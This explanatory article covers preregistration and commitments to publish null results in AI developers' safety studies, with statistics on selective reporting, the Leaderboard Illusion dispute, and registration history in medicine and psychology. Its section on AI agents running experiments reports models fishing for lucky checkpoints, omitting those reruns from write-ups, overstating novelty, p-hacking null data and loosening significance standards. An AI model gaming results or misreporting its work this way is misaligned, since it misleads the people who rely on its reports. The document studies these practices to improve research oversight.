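# Preregistration and commitments to publish null results in AI developers' safety studies

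## What preregistration and publication commitments are

Preregistration is the practice of filing a time-stamped record of a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before anyone collects the data. A publication commitment is a promise, made before anyone knows the results, to publish them whatever they show. Both practices developed in research on human beings, especially in clinical trials, which remain the only field where preregistration is mandatory, according to Heinl, Franco and colleagues (2026) in *A call for preregistration of in vitro research*. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, noted that AI research venues did not require preregistration. This matters for safety because the companies that build AI models also run many of the safety studies of those models and choose which results to release.

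### An invented study, from plan to publication

Suppose a company is about to release a warmer, more agreeable version of its chatbot. Its safety staff worry that people will check a friendly assistant less carefully, so they plan an experiment. They will recruit 200 adults, randomly assign half to the old version and half to the new one, and ask everyone to answer questions about household finance with the chatbot's help. One of the chatbot's answers will be deliberately wrong, and the staff will count how many people copy it.

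The hypothesis is the statement that the study tests, here that people copy the wrong answer more often with the new version. The primary outcome is the one measurement that the main conclusion is based on, here the share of people who copy the wrong answer. Staff will also record how long people spend checking and how much they say they trust the chatbot. The analysis plan sets out which outcomes staff will compute, which tests they will use, whom they will exclude and how they will interpret the results.

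A company can suppress an unwelcome result before the main study begins. For example, if staff run a pilot with 30 people and the new version looks bad, a manager can call the pilot badly designed and cancel the project. Nobody outside the company would know the project had existed.

Suppose the pilot raises no concerns and the study goes ahead. In the study, 20 of 100 people copy the wrong answer with the old version, compared with 34 of 100 with the new one. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.025, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions really had the same effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The staff now have the result they feared, and the release is a few weeks away.

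The staff could now weaken or play down this result without lying. They could recruit more people, check the gap every day and stop when it has shrunk. They could lead with self-reported trust, which is the same in both groups. Or someone could notice that 15 people in each group finished in under ten minutes, and propose excluding them because people who rush are not paying attention. Many studies have a similar rule, and it is a reasonable one. In this study, though, people who rush are often those who copy an answer without checking it, which is the behaviour the staff set out to measure. Without them, the counts are 18 of 85 and 25 of 85, and the p-value rises to 0.22, so the difference is no longer statistically significant.

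The company has more choices when it reports the study. The authors could present it as a study of whether users like the new personality, with the wrong answer as a side issue. The company could also leave the study out of its model report (also called a system card or model card), the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. Or it could include a single sentence saying that an internal trial found no statistically significant increase in overreliance, which would be accurate for the 170 people who remained.

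Researchers call these defensible choices in design and analysis "researcher degrees of freedom". Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that they can inflate the rate of false findings even without intentional misconduct. The usual worry in psychology is p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps trying analyses until the p-value falls below 0.05. A developer that tests for harm has a reason to look instead for an analysis that shows no significant effect.

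### Why a non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent

A p-value of 0.22 cannot show that the new version does not make people overreliant, though a reader of the company's sentence would probably conclude that. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that the calculation assumes there is no effect, so it can produce evidence against that assumption but never for it. Halsey reports that about half of scientific papers still treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* also points out that a real effect can easily give a non-significant result when a study has too few participants or when their behaviour varies a lot.

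Such a result can leave a lot uncertain, as the invented trial shows. Among the 170 remaining people, the share who copied the wrong answer was 8 percentage points higher with the new version. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 5 points lower to 21 points higher, so the new version might be slightly safer or might double the rate of copying.

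Researchers who want to show that an effect is too small to matter need an equivalence test. They first state the smallest difference they would care about, and then test whether the data rule out anything that large. Halsey illustrates this with invented data on the heart rates of red deer, treating differences under 10 beats a minute as meaningless. The first test is whether the data exclude a difference above +10, and the second is whether they exclude one below −10. With p-values of 0.003 and 0.01, both tests succeed, and the researcher can conclude that any difference is negligible. With p-values of 0.003 and 0.437, the second test fails, and the right conclusion is that the study needs more data, although many researchers would have reported "no difference" in that case too.

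Suppose the chatbot company had decided beforehand that an increase of under 5 points was tolerable. Since the concern is harm, only the top of the matching 90% interval matters, and it reaches 19 points, so the trial fails the test badly. If the company had instead studied 2,000 people per group and found rates of 20% and 21%, the interval would run from about −1 to +3 points, and the company could fairly say it had ruled out an increase that mattered. Both are null results, meaning they do not show the effect the study tested for, but only the larger study is good evidence of safety. Even then, the company has to set the 5-point limit before seeing the data, because otherwise it could always pick a limit that its model passes.

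### What each remedy does

A registry is a database that date-stamps each study plan and preserves the original version. The Open Science Framework (OSF) and AsPredicted run general-purpose registries. Researchers can usually keep an entry private for a time before making it public. *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for AI evaluations proposed by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, describes this option.

If the chatbot company had registered its trial, the entry would list the share of people who copy the wrong answer as the primary outcome, give the sample size as 200, and contain no rule about fast finishers. Anyone who compared the entry with the published result would see that 30 people were missing. The company could still exclude them and explain why. Carro and colleagues stress that researchers can depart from a preregistered plan, and that preregistration is meant to make those departures visible.

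Registration also separates confirmatory analysis, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, from exploratory analysis, which searches data for new hypotheses. If staff noticed that people over 60 copied the wrong answer especially often, they could publish the observation as exploratory and run a new trial to test it. But they could not claim to have predicted it. Researchers call that practice HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after results are known", and *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* warns that people can do it unintentionally because of hindsight bias.

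Preregistration does not oblige anyone to publish. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists reporting all planned analyses as one of three key features of preregistration, alongside fixing the plan and posting it before the outcomes are visible. In practice, many registered studies are never shared. *An Inception-Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies Are Publicly Shared* followed up 169 studies that researchers had registered on the OSF by November 2017. After at least four years, 104 (61.5%) had been publicly shared. When asked why the others had not, researchers most often mentioned practical matters such as lack of time or a change of job, followed by null results and rejection by journals. Most of the unshared studies were therefore probably not deliberately concealed, but their results are still missing from the evidence base. The OSF makes hidden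 registrations public after four years, which substantially increased the number of studies that other scientists could learn about.

A publication commitment deals with the missing results, because a company that has promised to publish the chatbot trial cannot quietly drop it. But without a registered plan, the company could keep its promise by publishing the analysis of 170 people and saying it had planned that analysis all along. Outsiders also cannot check a general promise to publish every safety study unless they have a list of the studies the company started, which a registry provides.

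For this reason some proposals combine the two. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post on an online forum, suggested linking a registry to a publication venue that would guarantee space for a study regardless of its result. Journals that offer Registered Reports do something similar when they accept a paper before its results exist. However, the post judged the costs high and the chance of success low, and it suggested cheaper steps, such as small grants for researchers to write up negative results.

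### Three kinds of developer-run safety study

A developer-run safety study is one that a developer conducts, or commissions and controls. The study's subject determines what a null result means and whether the developer would welcome it.

**Trials with human participants** measure how a model affects people or what it helps them do. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one in which 981 people completed 28 days of ChatGPT use, in text or in one of two voice modes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) reports that the team preregistered its research questions about loneliness, socialization, emotional dependence and problematic use after a pilot with about 100 users. The developer would welcome a null result from a trial like this, which looks for harm, but OpenAI did not get a clean one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects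 of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), the full account of the trial, reports that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial did not control how long people chatted, so heavy use may not have been the cause. The developer would also welcome a null result from an uplift study, which measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task, often a hazardous one. It would be less happy with a null result from a trial of a protective feature, such as a warning meant to help users catch errors.

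**Tests of a model's behaviour or capabilities** usually need no human subjects. Testers give the model prompts or tasks and score the results. A null result typically means that the model did not show a dangerous ability, and the developer welcomes it because it supports a release. It can also mean that the testers did not try hard enough to bring the ability out. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a claim in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*: an external red team (people who deliberately try to make a model do harm) found no uplift above the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They observe that developers almost never publish the protocol behind these claims or the reasons for the threshold. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether the testers searched thoroughly.

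**Research on safety methods and model internals** tests whether techniques for controlling or understanding models work. A null result is usually unwelcome because it means that a method the developer has invested in does not work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published such a result about sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can hope to interpret. The team used them to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways that did not appear in the detectors' training data. Linear probes, which are much simpler classifiers, did better. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

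The DeepMind team did not think the work was a good fit for a paper and released it as informal notes. The team wrote that its own findings would not have been enough to make it change direction. Negative results from several other groups helped persuade it to lower the priority of fundamental work on sparse autoencoders. Later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cited a growing number of negative results as the reason for running its own tests. In those tests, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features planted in artificial data. If the earlier groups had not shared their negative results, other researchers would have had less reason to run such tests.

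Developers are generally more likely to leave null results unpublished when the results are unwelcome, and a publication commitment is the natural remedy. Some null results are good news for them, such as when a study searches a model's internals for signs of deception and finds none. Developers are likely to report these results with more confidence than they deserve, so a registered analysis plan helps more, particularly one that states how large an effect the study could have ruled out.

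### The developer's conflict of interest

Reassuring results help a developer release a model on schedule and satisfy customers and regulators, while worrying results can mean delay or expensive new safeguards. Carro and colleagues compare this to drug companies testing their own drugs, and they note that recent system cards give very little information about whether the developer ran tests it did not report. Outsiders often cannot repeat the work because most leading developers keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) private. Without the weights, a researcher can question the public chatbot but cannot examine its internals or remove its safeguards. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), even questioning the chatbot can be risky, because terms of service often prohibit safety research and researchers who expose flaws may lose their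 accounts or face legal action.

Direct evidence that a developer has held back unwelcome findings is harder to find. Gizmodo, summarizing an investigation by WIRED, reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Tom Cunningham, a researcher who left, told colleagues that the team was turning into an advocacy arm for the company. According to Windows Central, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dismissed the claims in an internal memo. The dispute concerns economics, not safety tests, and it relies on accounts from people inside the company. To work out who was right, outsiders would need a list of the studies the team had started.

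## How selective reporting distorts safety evidence

Selective reporting means publishing some studies, outcomes or analyses and omitting others because of what they show. A developer can choose among analyses of one study, studies it has run, or versions of a model it has tested. Each extra try makes it more likely that the result the developer wants will appear by chance. A reader who sees only the chosen result cannot tell how many tries came before it.

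### Choosing among analyses

Suppose a new safeguard does nothing, and a team tests it on several outcomes. Each test has a 5% chance of giving a significant result by luck, so the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20. If the team reports only the significant result, the p-value will be below 0.05 but will be very little evidence that the safeguard works.

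Different analyses of the same data usually overlap, so they tend to be right or wrong together. When they do, the chance of at least one false positive is lower than the formula for independent tests gives. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a team that ran 20 tests would need a p-value below 0.0025. The correction remains valid when tests overlap, but readers can apply it only if they know how many tests the team ran.

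Extra tests also help a developer that hopes to find no harm. Suppose a model harms users, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it. A single test misses the harm 20% of the time. With five independent tests, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and the developer can report that one. A Bonferroni correction would make this worse, because its stricter threshold makes each test more likely to miss the harm. Naming the primary outcome in advance does help.

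Researchers who experiment on AI models have far more to choose from than a handful of outcomes. Vaccaro showed this by testing whether language models share the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number just seen, known as anchoring. She combined nine models from three families with three system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment.

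For each version, she computed an index on which zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.0. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring. They could even have picked three models from different companies that all showed the effect and presented them as a robustness check.

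Vaccaro offers this as an illustration and does not say whether language models anchor. Some of the spread probably reflects real differences, since a model may anchor on one question and not on another. Readers could see that pattern in a report of all 2,430 results, but not in a report of only one.

Safety tests involve many of the same choices. For example, testers have to decide whether to include refusals in the total. If a model refuses 60 of 100 dangerous requests, answers 30 harmlessly and gives harmful help with 10, its rate of harmful answers is 10% with refusals included and 25% without them. Both figures are correct, and a developer that has seen both can report the lower one. Testers also choose how many words or tool calls to allow a model, and a smaller allowance can make it look less capable.

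Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents are unusually exposed to this kind of search because they are cheap and flexible. Running another version may take seconds and cost pennies. Experiments with people are also flexible, but recruiting and paying participants limits how many versions a researcher can try. Ordinary benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring leave less to adjust. The published paper on an agent experiment can also present one prompt without mentioning the dozens tried before it, so Vaccaro's proposed registration template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests.

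*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a further problem with timing. In a clinical trial, the data do not yet exist when researchers file their plan. But as soon as a language model is released, a researcher can run an analysis, revise it after seeing the result, and then register the version that worked.

### Choosing among studies

Publishing only some studies can mislead readers even if every published study followed its plan exactly and nobody altered any data. For example, a safeguard might reduce harmful answers by 2 percentage points, and many small studies might measure that reduction, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in its estimate) of 2 points. A study would then need an estimate of about 3.9 points to reach statistical significance, and roughly one in six would get there by luck. If the developer published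 only those, the average published reduction would be about 5 points, two and a half times the true one.

Selective reporting can distort studies of harm in the same way. Suppose a new model increases some harm by 4 points, and each study again has a standard error of 2 points. About half of the studies will find no significant increase. If only those are published, readers will see an average increase of about 2.4 points, and every paper will report no significant effect. Readers who had all the studies could combine them and see the harm clearly.

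Psychologists call this the file drawer problem, after the place where researchers leave disappointing studies. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal proposed judging how serious it might be by asking how many unpublished studies would overturn a published finding. Suppose three published studies each find an effect two standard errors above zero. By Rosenthal's method, eleven unpublished studies with an average effect of zero would be enough to make the combined result non-significant by a one-sided test. In practice it could take fewer, because studies that researchers leave out for being disappointing tend to average below zero.

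Eleven missing studies is a lot when each is a trial that takes months and involves hundreds of people, but not when each is an afternoon of automated tests.

### Choosing among model versions

Developers usually test several candidate versions of a model before choosing one to release. Each test score is partly luck, so the version with the best score is likely to have been lucky.

The size of the bias follows from the expected maximum of N noisy scores. Assume that all N versions are equally good and that their scores vary independently around the same true value in a bell curve. For a given score x to be the highest, one version has to land on x and the other N − 1 have to fall below it. Averaging over all values of x gives the expected maximum, in standard errors above the truth:

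E(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The table shows this alongside the chance of a false positive for the same number of tries.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one false positive | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
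| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 27 | 75% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.2 |

The best of 27 equally good versions scores, on average, about two standard errors above its true accuracy. On a test of 500 questions, if each version has a true accuracy of 60%, the best score would be about 64%. Most of this excess comes from the first ten or so versions, and testing more than 27 increases it only slowly.

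Developers prefer low scores on hazard tests, so selective reporting biases the results downward. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, each test consists of 200 attempts, and the developer can release the model without extra safeguards if it scores below 8%. A single test will produce a score below 8% about 14% of the time. If the developer tests five equally dangerous versions and reports only the lowest score, the chance that it is below 8% rises to 54%, and with ten versions it rises to 79%. With 27 such versions, the lowest score would be around 6% on average.

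Testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that looks safest is sensible if the versions do differ in safety. The mistake is to quote the winning score as though no other version had been tested. A developer can avoid this by testing the chosen version again on fresh prompts and reporting the new score.

#### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of this kind of selection in AI concerns capability rankings. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57% of the votes between them.

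Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested several versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. They counted the private versions by sampling contests from January to March 2025 and recording the models' answers about their own identity. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. The conference version of the paper adds that the provider with 27 private versions then made one model public, which ranked second.

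The researchers could not see the private scores, so they used simulations to estimate the benefit of private testing. In one, a provider picked the best from a family of versions with an average score of 1200. With 20 versions, the best score was about 50 points higher than it would have been without private testing. In another, a family of models that was weaker on average overtook a stronger one because its provider could choose among several versions, while the rival submitted only one.

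The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had scored well in their own tests. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticized.

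The leaderboard's operator, Arena, disputed the size of the effect. It said the simulated gain depends on how much the versions vary, a number the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would win a model fewer than 52% of votes against an equal one. It said this gain then shrinks towards zero as new people vote. Arena also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. On fairness, it said any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024.

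The criticism of the simulation is fair, and 50 points should not be taken as a measurement. The point about margins of error is weaker, because everyone agrees that the two identical copies differed only by chance, and a provider can exploit that kind of difference by publishing the higher score. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban providers from withdrawing scores and to limit how many versions they could test at once, suggesting three as an example. Arena instead promised to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes, if the provider had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

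The gain may also be smaller than the simple formula suggests because versions of one model often make the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has a correlation of r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.56, the best score among 27 versions is on average about 1.3 standard errors too high instead of 2. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that, across a range of plausible correlations, 27 related versions require the same statistical threshold as between 5 and 19 independent ones.

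Outsiders cannot measure the correlation among versions they have never seen, so Yang and Chen borrowed Rosenthal's approach and asked how many hidden versions there could be before a published lead lost statistical support. They applied this to another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. At a correlation of 0.56, the top model's lead would keep that support if its maker had chosen from 13 versions but not if it had chosen from 20. Selection was a secondary problem on that leaderboard. Of 394 claims that one model beat the model ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before the researchers allowed for hidden versions, because the gaps were too small for the number of questions.

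This evidence is about which chatbot people prefer or which model answers more questions correctly, and it does not show that any developer has picked the lowest of several hazard scores. The same arithmetic applies to hazard scores, though, and there too a company has many candidates and outsiders see one. Arena's main defence, that votes collected after release gradually correct a lucky score, applies less well. A hazard score in a model report usually comes from a test that the developer ran before release, and no stream of new data corrects it afterwards.

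Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboard operators ask providers for the number of candidates and a record of how they fixed the list before seeing any benchmark results. A developer could supply both for its hazard tests. The number alone would not be enough, because a developer might repeatedly adjust a model in response to its scores rather than only choose from a fixed list.

### When AI agents run the experiments

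AI agents can now write code, run experiments and draft the paper with little human help, so extra tries take even less effort. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way to train a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen.

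Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, a form of best-of-N selection that gives a useless method more chances to look good. The transcripts show that both had recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable described some of its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out.

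The write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups contained no direct falsehoods but omitted the facts a reader would need to see that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both. This was a single task. Both companies have since released stronger models, but two newer models that Epoch AI tried had the same problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based partly on the human invention, which it did not mention, and Fable 5.1 presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty.

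In a larger experiment, reported in *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. An honest test planned in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time, the lowest rate of the four. GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and the highest rate was 98%. A researcher would have a 54% chance of finding at least one significant result after about 15 independent tests, and an 88% chance after about 41.

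Some of the agents tried to correct for running many tests. This did not solve the problem, because a correction requires a fixed list of tests and the agents had drawn up their lists after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a check that would be impossible with a human researcher. Once an AI agent has chosen its analysis, they reset it and rerun it many times on random portions of the data. They then divide how often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable by how often it chooses it overall. If the results had no influence on the choice, this ratio would be 1. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by the ratio gives the corrected one, so a p-value of 0.03 with a ratio of 2 becomes 0.06. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate back close to 5%.

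On real economic data, agents differed a good deal in how much a favourable result affected which analysis they reported. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. In a separate application to data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search but was still 2.42 times as likely to report its chosen analysis when it looked favourable. An agent's assurance that it has not searched for a good result is therefore poor evidence that it has not.

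The check assumes that the person wrote the instructions without looking at the data, so it misses cases where a manager at an AI developer reads a worrying result and asks the agent to try again. It also covers only the choice of analysis within one study, so it cannot detect a whole safety study that the developer decided not to publish.

Other evidence suggests that AI agents do not always skew their analyses when asked to. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told two agents to select, from the defensible approaches, the result closest to a hypothesis that predicted a negative effect. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. With 20 runs in each group, both changes were within the margin of error.

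One of the agents changed mainly its verdict. In one run, it loosened its own standard and counted a result with a p-value of 0.10 in favour of the hypothesis. A registered analysis plan would expose that kind of change, but readers who saw only the verdict would miss it, even if all the estimates behind it were sound. These experiments used simulated, economic and social-science data, and how agents would behave if a developer asked them to show that its model was safe is still unknown.

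An automated research system can also be built in a way that makes it report selectively, without anyone asking for it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. Both systems scored their own experiments to decide which ones to write up, and the scoring had access to results on the test set, the data that researchers hold back for a final check. It favoured experiments that did well on the test set even when they had done badly in earlier stages. The researchers also checked whether the systems deliberately picked flattering measures or used test data during training, and found no evidence of either.

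If a developer's agents run 1,000 independent experiments on safety methods that do not work, about 50 will give a significant result at the 0.05 level by chance. Someone who reads only those 50 write-ups might find nothing wrong with any of them. A Bonferroni correction would accept only p-values below 0.00005, but the reader could apply it only if they knew about all 1,000 experiments. If the agents instead compare 1,000 equally good versions of one method, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard errors too high.

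One advantage of automation is that software can record every run. Luo and colleagues measured how much this helps by asking a language model to judge whether a project contained one of the faults they were studying. The model was right 51% of the time, about the same as chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that AI systems carry out on their own. Journals can't require them for a developer's internal studies, and a log would be as misleading as the paper if someone had removed the failed runs.

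## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medicine made registration compulsory after a dispute over withheld studies. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for withholding trials that linked one of its antidepressants to harm in young people. A public US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, had been running since 2000, but researchers were slow to use it.

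### How registration became compulsory

Medical journals acted first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that from 2005 its members would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. Registrations rose by 73% in five months, according to *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). Each journal enforces the rule itself by rejecting papers, and many still publish trials registered late or not at all. The rule does not require anyone to publish results.

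The US Congress added that duty in 2007, in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. For most trials of drugs and medical devices after the earliest phase, the sponsor or lead researcher has to register the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov and post summary results there, normally within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. The results go straight to the registry, so reporting them doesn't depend on a journal accepting them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the law and can impose fines of up to $10,000 a day, as Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) explains.

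The law did little for older trials, including those behind many drugs that doctors still prescribe. In 2013 the physician Ben Goldacre, the charity Sense about Science, the *BMJ* and others launched AllTrials, a campaign for researchers to register every trial, past and present, and to report its methods and results. AllTrials has no legal powers and relies on petitions and public pressure. GlaxoSmithKline was among the companies that signed up.

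### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies were registering trials privately long before public registration. A company that wants to use a trial to support an application to sell a drug in the US has to file the protocol with the FDA, including the exact methods of analysis. It later has to report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data, which FDA statisticians check. The company therefore cannot hide a failed trial from the FDA or swap its primary outcome for a more favorable one.

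*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA files on 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same drugs. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they had been positive, and only 3 were published as not positive. Doctors who relied on journals would have seen 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA had judged 51% of all the trials positive. The average benefit over placebo also looked about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA data, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31.

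For all 11 misleading articles, the primary outcome in the FDA's files was not significant. Nine left it out, and two gave more prominence to a favourable secondary result. Turner and colleagues could not tell how far the missing trials were due to companies and how far to rejection by journals.

Registration with the FDA had protected the FDA's own reviewers from selective reporting, but it did not help doctors, who were reading the journals.

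The 2022 study repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). For the older drugs, they had accurately reported 11% of negative trials (4 of 37, by a slightly different count from the 2008 paper's). Journal articles exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. The exaggeration almost disappeared in an analysis limited to doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

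The list of trials in the 2022 paper suggests that public registration made negative trials more likely to be published. Of the 15 negative trials, eight have a public registry number, and all eight appeared in a journal in some form. Six of the other seven never did. However, the trials without numbers may simply be older, and five of the six unpublished ones tested the same drug, vilazodone.

Registration did not guarantee an accurate article either. Two of the eight registered trials appeared only in a combined paper, which handled patients who dropped out differently than planned. This change made the combined result significant. The planned method would have given a p-value of 0.27.

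Turner and colleagues think the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway. The newer trials were also about three times as large, with a median of 440 patients, and a large trial is harder to leave unpublished without anyone noticing.

### Heart disease trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones.

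The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the other outcomes in the later trials. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main result afterwards, almost half of these trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate.

The timing fits less well. Of the 25 registered trials, 18 had started before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so researchers must have registered them while they were under way. A late registration can still prevent outcome switching if nobody has seen the results, but Kaplan and Irvin do not report how far along each trial was when it was registered. The sample also has no trials published between 1997 and 1999, so it cannot show whether the success rate fell suddenly when registration began or had been falling for years.

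The two groups of trials also measured different things. Many of the earlier ones had primary outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which are easier to change than the risk of a heart attack. This does not explain the whole drop, because among trials whose primary outcome was deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, about 7 of 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

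Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, so tougher comparison treatments were probably not the cause. But ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves a new treatment less room to help, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. They did not conclude that registration caused the change, and they were right not to, because there were few trials and much else changed at the same time.

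### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration in psychology

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, the psychologists Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with Registered Reports, which a journal accepts before the results exist. Authors reported that the data supported their first hypothesis in 96% of the 152 ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The figure of 96% is implausibly high. If a share t of hypotheses is true, and a study has a probability w of detecting a true effect (its statistical power), then the expected share of positive results is

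tw + 0.05(1 − t)

The second term covers the 5% of false hypotheses that give a significant result by chance. If half of the hypotheses are true and power is 80%, the formula gives 42.5%, which is close to the rate in Registered Reports. Even if every hypothesis were true, the average study would need 96% power for 96% of results to be positive, and it would need more if some were false. Psychology studies are notorious for low power. Part of the excess comes from the scoring, which counted partial support as positive, but selective reporting most likely explains the rest.

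Nobody assigned researchers to Registered Reports at random, so it is harder to say how much of the gap the format itself produced. Guaranteed publication appeals most to researchers who expect a null result, so they may use the format for their riskier hypotheses. *Positive result rates in psychology*, Scheel's 2019 conference report on an earlier version of the study, found that 42 of 68 Registered Reports repeated earlier work, perhaps often because someone doubted it, while none of the ordinary papers did. Among the Registered Reports, 36% of the replications and 54% of the original studies had positive results. Leaving out the replications therefore narrows the gap from 53 percentage points to 42, although only 26 Registered Reports remain.

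Ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. Effect sizes were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but the difference was not significant.

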